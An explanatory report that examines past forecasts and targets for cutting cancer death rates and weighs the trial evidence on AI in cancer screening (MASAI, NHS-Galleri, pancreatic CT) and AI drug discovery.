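In the 1980s the National Cancer Institute adopted the goal of halving the American cancer death rate between 1980 and 2000. The rate was still rising, so the institute could not base this goal on the trend and instead added up the expected effects of specific measures, as its director, Vincent DeVita, explained in *The Next Fifteen Years*. Halving the share of people who smoked by 1990 would lower the death rate by 15%. Fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer would contribute 3%, wider use of existing treatments 10% to 15%, and treatments already in sight another 10%. These total 38% to 43%, and the rest would presumably have come from better diets. The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* reported that the institute wanted a budget of nearly $1.5 billion for this in 1986, rising to more than $2 billion in 1990.

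The statisticians Bailar and Smith (1986) concluded in *Progress Against Cancer?* that the plan would fail. They pointed out that the age-standardised death rate had risen from 170 per 100,000 in 1962 to 185 in 1982, an increase of 8.7%. "We are losing the war against cancer", they wrote, and they called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure". When they left out lung cancer, the rate had fallen 13% since 1950 instead of rising. But when they also left out stomach and cervical cancer, which had declined for reasons largely unrelated to treatment, the rate had hardly changed in 30 years. A federal cancer official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the institute's goals were realistic.

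Bailar and Smith were right about the goal. Bailar's later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem*, uses a newer standard population and gives cancer death rates of 210 per 100,000 in 1984, 215 in 1991 and 203 in 1999, a fall of about 3% over 15 years. By 1992, the chairman of one of the institute's own advisory boards had called the objectives "wishful thinking", according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals*.

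Figures in the same article help explain the failure. Smoking among adults had fallen from about 33% in 1980 to 25% in 1990, well short of a halving. Mammography had spread quickly, from under 15% of women to 40%, but the institute was aiming for 80%. Adding up causes is a better method than extending a trend line, but the forecast is only as accurate as its assumptions about how many people will stop smoking or come for a scan.

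The rising trend the pessimists cited was an even worse guide to later death rates than the institute's plan. The death rate peaked in 1991, five years after their article. If it had kept rising by 0.5% a year, it would have been 17% higher in 2023 than in 1991, instead of 34% lower.

Bailar and Smith expected prevention to help and did not predict an endless rise, but they judged current treatment by the figures for 1982. Doctors who wrote to the journal objected that those figures were out of date. Many women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed in the mid-1970s, before chemotherapy after surgery was common. According to another letter, death rates in every five-year age group under 50 were markedly lower in 1980 than in 1950. The overall rate did not show this because most cancer deaths occur at older ages, where rates were still rising.

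Bailar made a much better forecast 11 years later, in *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997). The rate had fallen by only 1% from its peak, but Bailar and Gornik predicted that the decline would continue, and would "surely resume" if interrupted, because Americans had been giving up smoking for decades. They based their forecast on a known cause with a known delay, and they were right.

Their predictions about treatment were less accurate, as they had only past disappointments to go on. They noted that hopes for molecular medicine sounded like earlier hopes for immunology and other fields. Immunotherapy later became one of the main reasons melanoma deaths fell.

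The American Cancer Society set a similar goal in 1996, to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. The American Cancer Society (2016) found that the rate had fallen by 26% overall, by 32% among men and by 22% among women. It fell most where doctors and governments had effective tools. Among men, the death rate fell by 53% for prostate cancer, 47% for colorectal cancer and 45% for lung cancer. Outside the most common cancers, it fell by 13% among men and 17% among women.

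Governments and charities have kept setting such targets. The Department of Health and Human Services wanted a 21% fall from the 1999 level by 2010, and the American Cancer Society (2019) called for a 40% fall between 2015 and 2035, based on the better trends among college graduates. The table compares the pace each goal required with the result. The figures for 2010, 2035 and 2047 assume the 1.5% annual fall that Siegel and her co-authors measured for 2001–2023.

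| Goal | Fall wanted | Pace needed per year | Result, or projection at 1.5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Cancer Institute, 1980–2000 | 50% | 3.4% | Very little change |
| American Cancer Society, 1990–2015 | 50% | 2.7% | 26% |
| Department of Health, 1999–2010 | 21% | 2.1% | About 15% |
| American Cancer Society, 2015–2035 | 40% | 2.5% | 26% |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2022–2047 | 50% | 2.7% | 31% |

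This record is a reason for caution about bold targets, but a missed target is not quite the same as a failed forecast. The American Cancer Society wrote that a good goal should stretch what people think they can achieve. Officials also set modest goals and met them. The Department of Health and Human Services aimed to lower the cancer death rate to 130 per 100,000 by 2000, and the country reached that rate in 1995. The figure is low because it used the much younger population of 1940 as its standard.

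### How the decline in heart disease stalled

Heart disease is a clear example of a good trend that slowed. Stephen Sidney and colleagues reported in *JAMA Cardiology* in 2016 that the American death rate from heart disease fell by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2011, more than twice as fast as the rate for cancer. Over the next three years, the heart disease rate fell by only 0.8% a year. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*, which follows deaths through 2024, also treats 2011 as the turning point.

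In 2011 the rate was about 174 per 100,000. Twelve more years at the earlier pace of decline would have brought it down to about 111, but in 2023 it was 161. The gap amounts to roughly 200,000 deaths in that year. The pandemic does not explain the gap, because the rate was already about 161 in 2019.

Researchers still disagree about the causes. The main suspected causes are rising obesity and diabetes, and the earlier gains from less smoking and from drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol may also have been running out. A forecaster in 2011 would have had more reason to trust the heart disease trend than the cancer trend, since it was steeper and had lasted longer, but it was cancer deaths that kept falling at their usual pace.

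### From AI progress to fewer deaths

AI forecasters often extrapolate too, but from the progress of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. He had good reason to be impressed, because the best programs' error rate on a standard test of recognising objects in photographs had dropped from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015.

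Radiologists did not become redundant. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He mainly misjudged how the software would affect hospitals' need for radiologists. They also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and demand for scans kept growing.

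The best-known measure of recent AI progress has the same limitation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times how long skilled people need for various tasks, most of them in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In a 2025 paper, Kwa, West and colleagues reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024.

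AI has progressed very rapidly, but METR measures this progress in hours of mostly computer work, and nobody knows how many deaths a doubling in those hours would prevent. At one doubling every seven months, AI systems improved about a hundredfold between 2019 and 2023, while the cancer death rate kept falling by 1.5% a year. Those years are too early for a fair test of AI's effect on deaths, but they show that AI progress and the death rate can move independently for a while. Drug development gives another reason for caution. Laboratory tools improved enormously over several decades, yet each new drug became more expensive to develop, a pattern called Eroom's law.

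Amodei's optimism also starts from an extrapolated death rate. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year, so human science was on course to eliminate most cancer this century, and AI would bring the same progress sooner. His figure is somewhat high for the United States. He was also assuming that the decline would have continued for many decades and that research drove it, but much of the decline came from people giving up cigarettes.

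Even if the assumption is right and AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, people would still die of cancer. A century of 1.5% annual declines would lower the death rate by 78%, and a century of declines at Amodei's 2% would lower it by 87%. Either would be one of the greatest achievements in the history of medicine.

### What would justify expecting a break

Death rates can fall suddenly even when past progress has been slow, and medicine has produced at least one such drop. The American death rate from HIV rose until 1995. Between 1996 and 1997 it fell by almost half, after doctors began to combine several drugs that attack the virus in different ways. Nobody could have predicted this drop from earlier death rates, but trials gave good warning of it. In early 1996 they showed that adding one of the new drugs sharply reduced deaths among patients with advanced disease.

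Cancer is a harder case than HIV, because the HIV drugs had a single virus to attack. Suppose researchers found a drug that halved deaths from lung cancer, the deadliest cancer, and every patient received it immediately. The overall cancer death rate would fall by about 11%, about as much as it now falls in eight years. Several advances of that size, in different cancers, would have to arrive within a few years of each other to bring the rate close to zero by 2036.

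The best evidence that AI was about to sharply lower death rates would be randomised trials in which treatments found with its help greatly reduced deaths from several common cancers. An earlier but weaker sign would be a clear rise in the share of new drugs that succeed in phase II and phase III trials. The national death rate would be among the last figures to change, and joinpoint regression would then need a few more years of data to confirm the change in slope.

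Forecasters can also model the causes directly. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian paper on whether the country could halve its cancer death rate by 2050, uses OncoSim, a computer simulation of the population that can estimate how a given measure, such as more screening, would affect future deaths. Someone who expects AI to end cancer could make a similar calculation by stating which cancers would become curable, by what date, and for how many patients. The National Cancer Institute's failed plan shows that such a forecast can be wrong, but also that people can check it against data along the way. By 1992, it was clear from the smoking figures that the plan was off course.

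Extrapolation still has a good defense. Forecasts have to start somewhere, usually with the base rate, meaning what has happened in similar cases before. Past trends have often been poor guides, but the alternatives have often done worse. *A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (Byers, Barrera and colleagues, 2006) checked progress roughly halfway to 2015. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* later reported that the Society expected only about half of the 50% fall to be achieved. The final figure was 26%, so for those years extending the trend gave a better forecast than the goal did.

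That objection is largely right, especially over short periods, when most of the causes have no time to change. It is weaker over ten years or more, and it depends on which past cases count as similar. At the speeds Siegel and her co-authors measured, the American cancer death rate has risen by at most 5% and fallen by at most 14% over any ten years since 1975. Those who expect AI to end cancer would answer that those decades are the wrong comparison because none of them had comparable technology. They may be right, but a technology's newness is a reason for more uncertainty in both directions, and it is not enough to estimate how much death rates will change. Until trials show large reductions in deaths, a fall of about 14% over the next ten years is the more reasonable first estimate, with a wide margin on either side.

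## What AI does in cancer screening, and what the trials found

The evidence for AI in cancer care is strongest in screening, partly because researchers have tested it there in two randomised trials with more than 100,000 people each. In Sweden, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) found more cancers with much less work. In England, a trial of a blood test that uses AI to look for many cancers at once missed its main goal. Neither trial has shown that screening with AI reduces deaths.

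### How AI helps to read a mammogram

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Each reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. The second reader catches some tumours that the first misses, but breast radiologists are scarce, so programmes would like to save the second reading for the images that need it.

In the Swedish trial, women had their usual mammogram, and software then gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists then decided whether to call the woman back for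 more tests.

This is narrow AI. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 earlier examinations from over ten countries. It saves work because high scores are rare. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, so each needed about 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a saving of 45%, close to the 44% the researchers measured.

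### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which include tumours the readers missed and tumours that grew quickly after a clear screen.

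| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of the cancers in the table that radiologists found at screening. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they cleared.

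MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the usual rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is 18% above the usual rate, so the method narrowly passed.

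Many headlines announced that AI had cut interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction because the confidence interval extended above 1. The difference was about 11 fewer cancers among 53,000 women, or one for every 4,700 screened, and the interval ranged from about 33 fewer cancers to 17 more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

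The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers reported them only descriptively and the numbers are small.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but finding harmless tumours raises sensitivity as much as finding dangerous ones. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If there had still been 93 interval cancers, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78%, about two-thirds of the whole gain.

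So most of the extra cancers were probably not ones that would have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round or later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the hopeful view, because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This gives the panel's view some support, since invasive tumours are more likely to be dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts. But overdiagnosis would also be likely to produce small tumours that have not spread.

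MASAI gives good evidence that a well-run programme can nearly halve its reading work without missing many more cancers. This is useful where radiologists are short of time, even if AI prevents no additional deaths.

### Mammography studies in other countries

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the largest study so far, PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women in Germany. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called slightly fewer women back (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3). But the radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, more careful radiologists might have used the AI more often, but would have found more cancers even without it.

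According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens after Denmark introduced AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. That comparison was not randomised either. But Sweden, Germany and Denmark all had between 1.0 and 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

Averages across more studies are less impressive. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found almost no difference in detection between reading with AI and double reading without it (a ratio of 1.01, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.07). This is partly because programmes use AI in different ways. Some replace one of the two radiologists with it, mainly to save work. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish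 study of that approach, detection rose by only 4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews these trials, calculates an average for three of them but advises readers not to use it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

Press reports also give two figures for the extra cancers found in MASAI, 20% and 29%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning and skills, explains that the 20% figure comes from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, when the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The 29% figure is for all participants.

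Software that does well on old images may also need adjusting before hospitals can rely on it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 past mammograms, the system flagged a quarter of the cancers that doctors had later diagnosed between screening appointments. When the researchers ran it on new images at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging a mammogram because the new images differed too much from the old ones.

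In November 2026 the NHS began inviting women to a larger randomised trial, EDITH. NHS England expects nearly 700,000 participants over three years, according to *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*, lists three arms. In the first, two specialists read the images as usual. In the second, AI checks the images after a specialist has read them. In the third, AI sorts the images by risk before a specialist reads them. The primary outcomes are again cancers found and women called back, though the University of Warwick, which helps to lead the trial, plans four more years of follow-up.

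### A blood test for many cancers

Most kinds of cancer have no screening test. Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, is meant to fill part of that gap. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, and the chemical tags on this DNA, known as methylation, differ from those on DNA from healthy cells. Alexander, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin*, describe how a machine-learning classifier, a program trained to sort samples into groups, analyses methylation at more than a million DNA sites. The classifier then reports whether the pattern suggests cancer and, if so, in which organ the cancer probably began.

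GRAIL paid for NHS-Galleri, a trial of the test in England. All 142,250 participants, aged 50 to 77 when invited, were asked to give blood once a year for three years. The laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half of the participants and stored the rest. If a test was positive, the trial nurses referred the person for urgent investigation.

The primary endpoint was the number of stage III and IV cancers of 12 types that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. Stage III usually means that the cancer has grown or spread nearby, and stage IV that it has spread to distant organs. The designers had projected a fall of about 20%. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported 706 people with such cancers in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The ratio of the rates was 1.03 (confidence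 interval 0.92 to 1.14), so the trial missed its primary endpoint.

The stages moved in different directions, as a simple count of the 12 cancer types shows.

| Stage at diagnosis | Tested | Not tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I or II | 647 | 559 |
| III | 360 | 287 |
| IV | 341 | 394 |

Charles Swanton, an oncologist and one of the trial's two chief investigators, stresses the last row. He said in NHS-Galleri's announcement that stage IV cancers had fallen by more than 20%, that the effect had grown by the third year, and that for many cancers there is "a real gulf in outlook" between a stage IV diagnosis and an earlier one. On this reading, the test found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV, and the benefit didn't show in the primary endpoint because it combined the two stages.

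Richard Houlston, a geneticist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, disagreed when GRAIL announced its first results, before the full paper appeared. Pulse Today's *Blood test to detect 50 types of cancer fails to meet key* quotes him as saying that when a trial misses its main outcome, selected secondary findings are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit". He added that a shift towards earlier-stage diagnoses may be an unreliable sign of benefit to patients, since it can reflect overdiagnosis.

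Houlston is right about what the trial has established. Under the statistical plan, the researchers had to stop formal testing once the primary endpoint failed, and Sasieni and colleagues say the confidence intervals for the secondary results should not be used to test hypotheses. Swanton's figure of more than 20% also covers only the second and third rounds. The fall over all three rounds was 14%, with a confidence interval that just reaches no effect (0.74 to 1.00).

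The total over all three rounds is a fairer comparison than the later rounds alone, because finding a cancer in the first round removes it from the later counts, while an equivalent cancer in the control group stays hidden and may appear in them. There is still a case for looking at the later rounds, since the first round picks up a backlog of undiagnosed tumours that a long-running programme would already have cleared. Investigators had also planned to look at stage IV before they saw the data, and the result fits what a working test would produce, so it is a good reason to keep following the participants.

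The test's accuracy limits what it can do. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri*, report that 937 of 1,801 positive results, or 52%, led to a cancer diagnosis. Only 0.45% of tests in people without cancer were false alarms, which is very low for a screening test. But the test was positive for only 37% of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the first blood sample, and for 27% in each of the next two rounds. It detected more of the 12 deadly types, 48% to 63%. About two-thirds of the cancers it missed were at stage I or II, when early detection could help most.

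### Why an earlier stage may not save a life

NHS-Galleri was the first screening trial to use the incidence of late-stage cancer as its primary endpoint, according to *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*. Stage is a surrogate for deaths from cancer, the usual endpoint, and researchers have little experience judging how large a shift in stage must be to save lives.

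Screening can reduce late-stage cancers without reducing deaths, as a British trial of ovarian cancer screening found. In 2021, Usha Menon and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a yearly blood test, followed by ultrasound where needed, had reduced stage IV ovarian cancers by about a quarter. But after some 16 years of follow-up, the screened women were no less likely to die of ovarian cancer. Apparently, catching the disease somewhat earlier had not made it curable often enough to lower the death rate. Screening for lung or bowel cancer could have a different effect on deaths, because the link between stage and survival varies by cancer.

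Even if the stage IV result in NHS-Galleri is real, the effect on deaths could be modest. The roughly 71,000 people tested had 53 fewer stage IV cancers of the 12 types. If earlier diagnosis saved a third of those patients, which is only an assumption, it would prevent about 18 deaths. Finding other cancers at stage I instead of III could add to that.

The investigators plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last trial visit. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, a paper on the trial's design, gives July 2024 as the end of the third round of blood samples, so the comparisons should come in about 2027 and 2030. But the trial was too small to reliably detect a realistic fall in deaths. If the 2027 comparison shows no difference, it will be hard to tell whether the test does not save lives or the trial was too small to show that it does.

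### From more cancers found to fewer deaths

Kuchana, Repalle and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, reviewed AI for 18 kinds of cancer and found no randomised evidence that it lowers deaths from breast or prostate cancer, the two for which it is most advanced. The evidence for the other cancers was weaker still. This was a narrative review, which allows more freedom in weighing studies than a formal meta-analysis does. Hardly any trials have been large or long enough to show an effect on deaths, so AI may still prevent them. But claims that AI screening already saves lives rely on surrogate outcomes rather than measured deaths.

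During colonoscopy, AI helps doctors find more adenomas, the small growths from which most bowel cancers develop. Adenoma detection is only a surrogate for preventing cancer, however, and Kuchana and colleagues cite analyses of 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients that found no improvement in detecting advanced growths and no fall in cancer incidence. The extra adenomas may be mostly small ones that seldom become cancer, although any benefit from removing them would take many years to appear.

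Overdiagnosis could also raise detection without lowering deaths. In NHS-Galleri, doctors diagnosed 3,637 people with cancer in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues think most of the 237 extra diagnoses are cancers found early, partly because people with positive tests in earlier studies had about average survival for their cancers. Survival would probably have been better if many of the tumours were harmless. They acknowledge that the current data cannot settle the question. If they are right, the control group's total should gradually catch up as its undetected cancers cause symptoms, whereas a lasting gap would suggest overdiagnosis.

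Finding a dangerous tumour early helps only if doctors can treat it better then than they could later. For some cancers, such as early bowel cancer, surgery often cures the patient. For others, patients may appear to survive longer mostly because survival is counted from an earlier diagnosis (lead-time bias). Better drugs also change how much early detection helps. A drug that cured advanced breast cancer would save lives but leave fewer deaths for mammography to prevent.

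Screening also can't help people who don't attend. In 2024/25 the NHS invited 2.75 million women for breast screening and about 70% attended, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI in world's*. That left more than 800,000 unscreened. If attendance rose from 70% to 90%, and the additional women had cancer as often as the others, radiologists would find about 29% more cancers, the same increase as in MASAI, without any new technology. AI could help indirectly if it freed enough staff to run more clinics. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, warns that AI won't be a quick fix, since more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

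In the American breast cancer models, mammography accounts for about a quarter of the 37 deaths averted per 100,000 women in 2019, or roughly 9. If AI made mammography 20% better at preventing deaths, which no trial has shown, the breast cancer death rate would fall by about 2 per 100,000, from 27 to 25. That would be a worthwhile gain from cheap software, but far too small to make breast cancer rare.

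### Pancreatic cancer

AI could make a larger difference where doctors now find most tumours too late. About 13% of people with pancreatic cancer survive five years. *Diagnosis methods for pancreatic cancer with the technique of deep learning* reports that surgery offers the only real chance of long survival, but only about 20% of patients are suitable for it by the time they are diagnosed. The disease causes few symptoms at first, and an early tumour can look much like the healthy tissue around it on a CT scan, which combines many X-rays into a detailed image. Radiologists miss about 40% of tumours smaller than 2 cm.

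*Prospective clinical validation of a novel artificial intelligence system for real-time detection* puts five-year survival at about 84% for patients with earliest-stage tumours that surgeons can remove. The gap between 13% and 84% overstates what early detection could achieve, partly because of lead-time bias and partly because some tumours found this early may be unusually slow-growing. But even a fraction of that gain would be a major advance against one of the deadliest cancers.

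The software already performs well on scans. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a leading study in which researchers trained a system called PANDA on 3,208 patients to find tumours on CT scans taken without contrast dye, which normally helps tumours stand out. It beat the average radiologist by 34.1% in sensitivity. Because PANDA doesn't need dye, hospitals could run it on scans taken for other reasons.

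In the other study, PANORAMA, researchers compared AI with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on scans with contrast dye, which doctors choose when they suspect a tumour. The AI scored 0.92 and the radiologists 0.88. The score is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AI's lead was much smaller on these scans, which radiologists are used to reading when they look for tumours.

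False alarms matter a great deal when a disease is rare. In a test on the past records of 20,530 patients, PANDA correctly cleared 99.9% of those without pancreatic cancer. Suppose a hospital group ran it on the scans of 100,000 people, 20 of whom had an undiagnosed tumour, and it found 18 of the tumours. It would also flag about 100 people without cancer, so only 18 of about 118 alarms would be real. The people wrongly flagged would face further scans and perhaps a biopsy. That might still be acceptable for a cancer this deadly if early surgery saved enough of the 18.

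Nobody has yet shown that using AI to detect pancreatic cancer on scans would save lives. PANDA's large test used old records, and the radiologists in PANORAMA were reading scans for a study, so neither could show whether patients would be diagnosed sooner, have surgery more often or live longer. No screening programme for pancreatic cancer has a proven benefit, and *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer* notes that experts do not currently recommend screening the general population. To find out whether the software saves lives, researchers could switch it on in a randomly chosen half of a large group of hospitals and compare pancreatic cancer deaths among everyone scanned in each half.

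## What AI does in drug discovery, and how its drugs fare in trials

Better screening can prevent only some cancer deaths, so much of the hope for lower death rates depends on new drugs. AI has shortened the search for promising molecules, and an unusually large share of those molecules pass phase I safety trials. There is little evidence so far that they do better in phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works. By the end of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug designed by AI.

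### The steps where AI helps

Researchers first choose a drug target that seems to drive the disease. They work out its shape, look for a molecule that attaches to it and changes what it does, and test the molecule in cells and animals. If the molecule still looks promising, they decide which patients to try it in. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares the target to a lock and the drug to a key, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*.

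To find a target, software searches biological data for proteins that may be involved in a disease. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, did this for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the researchers trained models on genetic and chemical data from patients, and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. They then filtered the candidates for proteins that a small molecule could plausibly act on and that would allow a new, patentable drug. These filters make sense for a company, but they don't show whether a protein causes the disease. The company chose an enzyme called TNIK.

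AlphaFold has made the next step, finding the target's shape, much easier for many proteins. Newer systems also predict how a drug will attach. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, reports that Isomorphic's latest system was about 76% accurate on a test of predicting how antibodies fit their targets, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic keeps the system private, so outside scientists can't easily reproduce its results.

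AI has changed the design of molecules more than any other part of drug discovery. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, software generated molecules that would bond to a particular spot on the enzyme TNIK and fill a deep pocket in it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate took about 18 months.

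How much time that saves depends on the estimate of how long this early work used to take. Santoro (2026), in an essay on the economics of AI drug discovery, says four to six years, while Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, says three to four. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives two and a half to four years as the usual time, compared with 12 to 18 months for 22 of Insilico's candidates. The saving is therefore between one and about five years.

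AI can also help choose the disease or group of patients in which to test a drug, but fewer companies use it this way. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at AI-supported drug programmes at small companies. Most used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that scientists already knew. Only a handful used it both to find the target and to design the molecule.

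### Why molecules are easier than targets

Santoro argues that machine learning suits molecule design because there is a great deal of data and because firm rules of chemistry and physics determine whether a molecule holds together and fits a protein. Researchers can also check a prediction in the laboratory. AlphaFold's developers had especially good data to train and test it on, since scientists had already worked out roughly 170,000 protein structures over sixty years, according to The Business Times' *AI for life science*.

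Nothing comparable exists for targets. Suppose a protein is unusually abundant in scarred lungs. It may cause the scarring, result from it, or be part of the body's attempt to repair it. Data from patients can show that the protein and the disease occur together, but not which explanation is right. Experiments in cells and animals help, though they often mislead. The real test is to block the protein in patients and see whether they improve, which takes years for each protein.

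Most drugs that fail in trials attach well to their targets, but the targets were the wrong ones, according to the Hindustan Times article. A faster way to design drugs doesn't help much if nobody knows which target to choose.

Santoro goes too far, though, when he writes that AI has "largely conquered" the problem of badly designed molecules. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that Alex Devereson of the consultancy McKinsey attributes around a quarter of failures in mid- and late-stage trials to "off-target" safety problems, in which a drug has unintended effects on other parts of the body. These effects are hard for current models to predict, partly because a molecule can come into contact with thousands of different proteins in the body.

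Jean-Philippe Vert, chief executive of the AI company Bioptimus, says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that oncology probably benefits most from AI today because many tumours have a clear target, such as the overactive protein HER2 in breast cancer. Researchers can also read a tumour's mutations directly, whereas they can rarely take samples from the brain of a living Alzheimer's patient.

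But many companies are already working on the best-known targets. Bruce Booth, an investor in computational drug discovery, counts more than 100 drug programmes for each of the eight most popular targets worldwide, and he expects AI to make the crowding worse. Another drug for the same target may have fewer side effects or cost less, but it will usually prevent far fewer deaths than the first one did.

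### How often AI-discovered drugs pass each phase

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), gave the first estimate of these drugs' success rates. In phase I, 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded. The usual rate is 40% to 65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). In phase II, about 40% succeeded, which BCG considered ordinary.

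The samples are small. BCG's analysis covered about two dozen molecules, according to Santoro. If 21 out of 24 drugs pass phase I, the success rate is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 97%. Even the low end is better than most estimates of the usual rate. The phase II figure is much less certain. The investment-data firm PitchBook, which gives the same 40%, noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials, presumably in phase II. With four successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%.

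Roland's figures for 2026 come from IQVIA, a health-data company, and allow a fairer comparison. IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI, instead of relying on what companies said, and compared small companies that used AI with small companies that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-supported programmes passed phase I, substantially more than in the comparison group. In phase II, the two groups did about equally well. Roland calls the sample "relatively small" and notes that success rates across the industry did not change.

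Some reports claim an advantage in phase II. PitchBook compares its 40% success rate with an industry average of 29%, and PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* puts AI-focused companies at 45% against the same 29%, also on limited data. Much of the disagreement is about the baseline, since a 40% success rate is more than a third higher than 29% but would be ordinary if the usual rate were 40%. IQVIA's comparison with similar companies is more reliable, and it shows no clear advantage.

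Better molecules may not fully explain even the phase I result. Most of the programmes aim at known targets, and earlier drugs have often shown that people can safely tolerate having those targets blocked. These counts also treat a drug as successful when its developer moves it to the next phase, and a young company that depends on one or two drugs may continue where a large company would stop. Comparing companies of similar size partly corrects for this difference, but not for the choice of known targets.

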